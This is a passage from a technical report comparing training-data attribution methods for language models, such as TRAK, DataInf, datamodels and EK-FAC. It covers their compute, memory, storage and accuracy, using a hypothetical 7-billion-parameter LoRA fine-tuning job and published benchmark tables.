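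*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for attribution in language models. It uses practical tasks, partly because computing an LDS requires hundreds of retrained models. The three tasks are selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and finding the training examples that support a fact. The benchmark includes DataInf, EK-FAC, LESS, gradient dot products and RepSim, but not TRAK.

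For the unsafe-data task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style. No method was best on every task, and in some cases a simple classifier or text search matched or beat attribution. Only the data-selection task involves training new models on the chosen examples, and Jiao and colleagues didn't run DataInf on it. They therefore tested how well DataInf finds examples of a known kind, but not whether it predicts the outcome of retraining.

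None of these comparisons measures LDS for both TRAK and DataInf on the same LoRA model. Ilyas and Engstrom's Gemma-2B test comes closest, since it measures TRAK on a LoRA fine-tune, but it leaves out DataInf. The HyperINF experiments retrained LoRA models to test DataInf, but they used only five groups of examples per task and left out TRAK. DataInf's average correlation in those experiments was close to zero, and TRAK did no better than chance on Gemma-2B, but the two tests differ too much to show which method is more accurate.

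Such a comparison would be practical. If a LoRA fine-tune takes ten minutes on one GPU, an LDS based on 100 subsets with five runs each would need about 83 GPU-hours, and the same runs could be used to evaluate both methods.

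## Compute, memory and storage for one fine-tuning job

To compare the resource requirements of datamodels, TRAK and DataInf, suppose someone fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model for three epochs on 50,000 examples of 512 tokens each. The model has 32 layers of width 4,096, with rank-8 LoRA adapters on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each layer. Each of the 64 adapters has 65,536 trained parameters, for a total of about 4.2 million. The requirements for this hypothetical job are calculated from measured speeds.

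Those speeds come from LESS, which also computes LoRA gradients. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) lists LESS's running times on one A100 GPU as six hours for the warm-up training and 48 hours for the gradients. Counting repeats, the warm-up processed about 54,000 examples and the gradient computation about 1.08 million. At those rates, one gradient pass over 50,000 examples would take about 2 hours, the full fine-tuning run about 16 hours, and a run on half the data about 8 hours.

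### What each method needs

The number of runs that datamodels would need for this job is a guess. The table uses 20,000 because Park and colleagues used that many for a classifier fine-tuned on 50,000 examples of QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For TRAK, the table uses ten models and 8,192 dimensions. The GPU-hours exclude the original fine-tuning run.

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Gradient passes | Memory besides the model | Storage | GPU-hours to first scores |
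|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 20,000 on half the data | 0 | 4 GB | 168 GB, with every adapter kept | 160,000 |
| TRAK, ten models | 10 on half the data | 10 | 0.27 GB | 8.2 GB | 100 |
| TRAK, original model only | the original | 1 | 0.27 GB | 0.82 GB | 2 |
| DataInf, recomputing gradients | the original | 3 | 34 MB per query | almost none | 6 |
| DataInf, storing gradients | the original | 1 | 34 MB per query | 419 GB | 2 |

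One example's adapter gradient has 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each, so 50,000 such gradients take up 419 GB. Projecting each gradient to 8,192 dimensions reduces the total to 0.82 GB. The same arithmetic gives the 17.7 GB that Xia and colleagues report for LESS.

Every method also needs memory for activations and for the model, which takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight. TRAK needs additional memory for its 8,192 by 8,192 curvature matrix. DataInf needs it for two vectors per query, one for the query's gradient and one for the running total. The 4 GB for datamodels holds the list of which examples were in which subset.

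If gradients aren't stored, DataInf needs three passes for the first batch of queries and two for each later batch. The extra pass sets the damping by Kwon and colleagues' rule. At the \$4 per GPU-hour that Choe and colleagues quote, the first scores would cost \$24 with DataInf, \$400 with ten-model TRAK and \$640,000 with datamodels.

### Exact inversion

Inverting the large curvature matrices exactly is feasible in this job, although DataInf is designed mainly to avoid it. The matrix for one adapter takes 17 GB at four bytes per entry, which fits on an 80 GB GPU. Building and inverting all 64 matrices, one at a time, takes about $3.2\times10^{16}$ multiplications. A single gradient pass takes about $3.6\times10^{17}$, because it runs 25.6 million tokens forward and backward through 7 billion weights.

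Inversion therefore adds about a tenth of the work of a gradient pass. It needs slower, higher-precision arithmetic, so it might take an hour or two. It also requires the 419 GB of stored gradients, because without them a single pass would have to build all 64 matrices at once, which takes 1.1 TB of memory. Anyone who has stored the gradients can compare DataInf's scores with exact ones before relying on DataInf.

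### More queries

When DataInf recomputes gradients, its two passes take 4 hours, whether they process one query or a thousand. A thousand queries need 34 GB of working memory, which fits on an 80 GB GPU beside the model. If queries arrive one at a time, each needs its own two passes, and DataInf's total time reaches the 100 hours of ten-model TRAK at the 25th query.

Storing the gradients avoids recomputing them for each batch. Each batch then requires reading 419 GB twice, which takes about three minutes from a drive that reads 5 GB per second. At Choe and colleagues' price of \$0.03 an hour per terabyte, the storage costs about \$110 a year. Recomputing costs \$16 per batch, so storing is cheaper for seven or more batches a year.

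TRAK processes a new query in a few seconds because its stored vectors fit in GPU memory. Larger indexes have to be read from disk, and in one test on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that loading gradients took 96% of LoGRA's query time.

LoRA also makes it practical to store all the models trained for datamodels. An adapter takes up 8.4 MB, while a fully fine-tuned copy of the model would take up 14 GB. Once the 20,000 adapters are saved, a new query requires one forward pass with each (under half an hour in total) and then a regression.

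### More or fewer examples

The time for a run, the time for a pass and the size of the gradient store all grow in proportion to the number of training examples, so the break-even point between storing and recomputing stays at seven batches a year. But at 5 million examples, full adapter gradients take up 42 TB, which is awkward to store and read, while projected gradients take up 82 GB. At that size, projection is easier for anyone who expects many separate queries.

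Datamodels are more practical for small datasets. With 1,000 examples, a run on half the data takes about ten minutes. If 2,000 runs were enough for a good datamodel, they would take about 320 GPU-hours, or \$1,280. That is still far more than the other methods cost, but it could be worthwhile for an important question.

With the Woodbury identity, computing exact influence scores for 1,000 examples also takes very little compute, so there is little reason to accept DataInf's approximation. TRAK would need either a projection dimension of at most 1,000 or some damping.

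### Higher ranks and full fine-tuning

Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 hardly changes the time for a gradient pass, because most of the computation is in the frozen weights. It makes the adapter gradients eight times larger, so storing them takes 3.4 TB and costs about \$880 a year. Storing them then saves money only after 55 batches a year. DataInf can handle only about 125 queries at a time in the memory that held a thousand at rank 8. TRAK's projected vectors stay the same size.

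The curvature matrix for one rank-64 adapter would take up 1.1 TB, which rules out inverting it directly. The Woodbury identity still works because it uses a smaller matrix, which has one row per training example and takes up 10 GB at any rank. Computing and inverting these smaller matrices for all 64 adapters takes about a quarter as many multiplications as a gradient pass.

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory and storage. Training in 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages, or 112 GB for this model. One example's gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients of all 50,000 examples would take 700 TB. DataInf's two vectors would take 56 GB per query, leaving almost no memory to process queries together.

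An ordinary dense projection of full gradients also takes about five times as much computation as the gradient pass itself, whereas with LoRA it adds only about 0.5%. The two-sided projections of LoGRA and LoRIF avoid this. With the 64 numbers per weight matrix that Reddy and colleagues used, an index covering seven matrices in each of the 32 layers would take up only 1.4 GB. They chose that size for filtering data, though, and it may be too small to explain individual outputs accurately.

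### Cost and accuracy

The compute, memory and storage a method needs don't measure how accurate its scores are. Park and colleagues measured the accuracy of TRAK and datamodels along with their running time on one A100.

| Task | TRAK: models | Minutes | LDS | Datamodels: models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
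| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK was more accurate than datamodels in every row of the table and 125 to 275 times faster. With more training runs than the table covers, datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK.

Using more compute on a single model doesn't guarantee better scores. On QNLI, influence functions computed with LiSSA took 18,000 minutes, 28 times as long as TRAK, and reached an LDS of only 0.114. That time was extrapolated from a small sample of queries, and the LiSSA computation used only the last layer's gradients.

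The QNLI row also shows that counting trained models can understate TRAK's running time. Each datamodel run took about 9 minutes, while TRAK took 64 minutes per model, so computing and projecting the gradients took about six times as long as training. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, and the gradients covered all of them. In the LoRA job, by contrast, a training run on half the data takes 8 hours and a pass takes 2.

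Checking accuracy takes more compute than calculating most of the scores. An LDS test with 100 subsets and five runs on each would take 4,000 GPU-hours for this job, 40 times as many as ten-model TRAK. One run per subset would cut this to 800 GPU-hours but make the results noisier. If the scores will affect an important decision, the compute budget should include this test from the start.

Text search is a sensible baseline because it needs little computation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* estimates that selecting data takes about $8.3\times10^{18}$ operations with the gradient method LESS, $4.4\times10^{16}$ with text embeddings and $10^8$ with keyword search. A gradient method isn't worth the extra computation if it doesn't beat text search on the task.

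### How dattri-LLM reduces the computation

Software can change how much compute, memory and storage a job needs without changing the attribution method. Liu and colleagues' 2026 library, dattri-LLM, can represent a layer's gradient in two ways. The factorized form keeps the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs for every token. The materialized form is the ordinary gradient matrix, computed by multiplying these inputs and gradients together. Both forms represent the same gradient, so the scores differ only by rounding.

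For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs and an example of $T$ tokens, the factorized gradient has $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers and the materialized gradient has $N_iN_o$. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the factorized gradient is smaller for examples shorter than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, it has 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The form that takes less computation also depends on how many gradients are being compared. With $B_1$ training examples and $B_2$ queries, the dot products take on the order of

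$$B_1B_2\,T^2(N_i+N_o)$$

operations in factorized form and

$$(B_1+B_2)\,T N_iN_o+B_1B_2\,N_iN_o$$

in materialized form. For eight training examples of 512 tokens and one query, factorized computation takes about 17 billion operations in this layer and materialized computation about 77 billion. With 64 queries, the counts are about 1,100 billion and 627 billion, because each matrix is built once and then reused. dattri-LLM estimates both costs for every layer and operation and picks the lower one.

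In a test with a 410-million-parameter model, choosing automatically between building the full matrices and using factors was at most about 3% slower than the better fixed choice. Always building the full matrices took 16% to 50% longer at sequence lengths from 32 to 512 tokens, and always using factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

The factorized form mainly helps with full fine-tuning. In a rank-8 LoRA adapter, each thin matrix has only 32,768 entries, so the ordinary gradient is smaller than the factorized one for any example of eight tokens or more.

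### Speed and scale of dattri-LLM

Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries, LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson, on four H200 GPUs. They tested gradient dot products, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which omits EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest other library in each setting.

For K-FAC and EK-FAC, dattri-LLM and LogIX used small projected curvature matrices, while Kronfluence and Bergson used full-sized ones. The comparison between dattri-LLM and LogIX is therefore fairer, and dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast for these two methods. In a smaller test on one older GPU, it was only 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as LogIX, and it was hardly faster than the next-fastest tool on gradient dot products.

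The largest model had 110 billion parameters. On the four GPUs, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 sequences per second for dot products, 5.9 for K-FAC and 5.6 for EK-FAC. Bergson also completed the dot products, at 4.9 per second, but only dattri-LLM completed the curvature methods. At the EK-FAC rate, 50,000 sequences would take about two and a half hours. The test itself used 512 sequences and four queries, and it measured speed and memory but not attribution accuracy.

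The accuracy figures come from the separate leave-one-out experiment, in which Liu and colleagues removed 50 passages one at a time from a short full-parameter training run. Each cell in the table gives the average rank correlation between the method's scores and the measured effects, followed by the seconds needed to score 64 queries on one B200 GPU. A dash means the method ran out of memory or disk space.

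| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 / 10 | 0.526 / 51 | 0.437 / 73 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 / 28 | 0.639 / 103 | 0.633 / 170 |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 / 1,137 | – | – |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 / 15 | 0.420 / 50 | 0.303 / 126 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 / 17 | 0.434 / 447 | 0.402 / 3,444 |
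| TrackStar | 0.523 / 34 | 0.332 / 289 | 0.374 / 368 |
| SOURCE | 0.773 / 846 | 0.275 / 28,026 | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 / 1,265 | – | – |

On OLMo-3-7B, AdamW-influence with 8,192 entries per layer was much more accurate than EK-FAC with full gradients and about 20 times faster. The method also requires recording the optimizer's state during training, which its scoring time doesn't include. The test run had only 16 steps, whereas the hypothetical LoRA job would have about 4,700 with batches of 32. Saving Adam's two running averages for every adapter parameter at each step of that job would take about 157 GB. The finished adapter doesn't contain these averages, so recovering them would require repeating the run.

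People who mainly want a better model can also score examples during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model and dropped the half of each batch that looked least useful for summarizing dialogues. With LoRA, the best version lowered perplexity on that task from 6.31 to 4.87, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. In full fine-tuning, scoring raised the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds. These scores help select training examples but don't explain any particular output afterward.

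### Choosing a method

For the hypothetical job, DataInf with recomputed gradients is a good fit for one or two batches of queries, while storing the gradients is better for a longer investigation. The ten-model version of TRAK takes more computation but also shows how the training procedure behaves on other subsets of the data. The table compares the methods in other situations.

| Method | What it needs | What drives the cost | Situation it suits |
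|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Thousands of retrained models, or their outputs on every query | Number and length of training runs | Small datasets with short runs, or a reference for testing other methods |
| TRAK with several models | Models trained on random subsets, and projected gradients from each | Training runs plus gradient passes | Many queries about how a training procedure behaves |
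| TRAK with one model | The finished model and one set of projected gradients | One gradient pass | A first search, before a more careful test |
| DataInf | The finished adapter, with the training data or stored gradients | Two passes or two reads per batch of queries | A few batches of queries about one LoRA model |
| Exact damped influence | Stored adapter gradients | Inverting a matrix for each adapter | Small LoRA datasets, or checking DataInf's approximation |
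| LoRIF | The finished model and a compressed gradient index | One gradient pass, then reading the index | Many queries about a large, fully fine-tuned model |
| EK-FAC | The finished model and its training data | A new gradient pass per batch of queries | A few important queries about a fully fine-tuned model |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimizer states recorded during training | Number of training steps and gradient entries kept | Explaining one particular run, planned before training starts |
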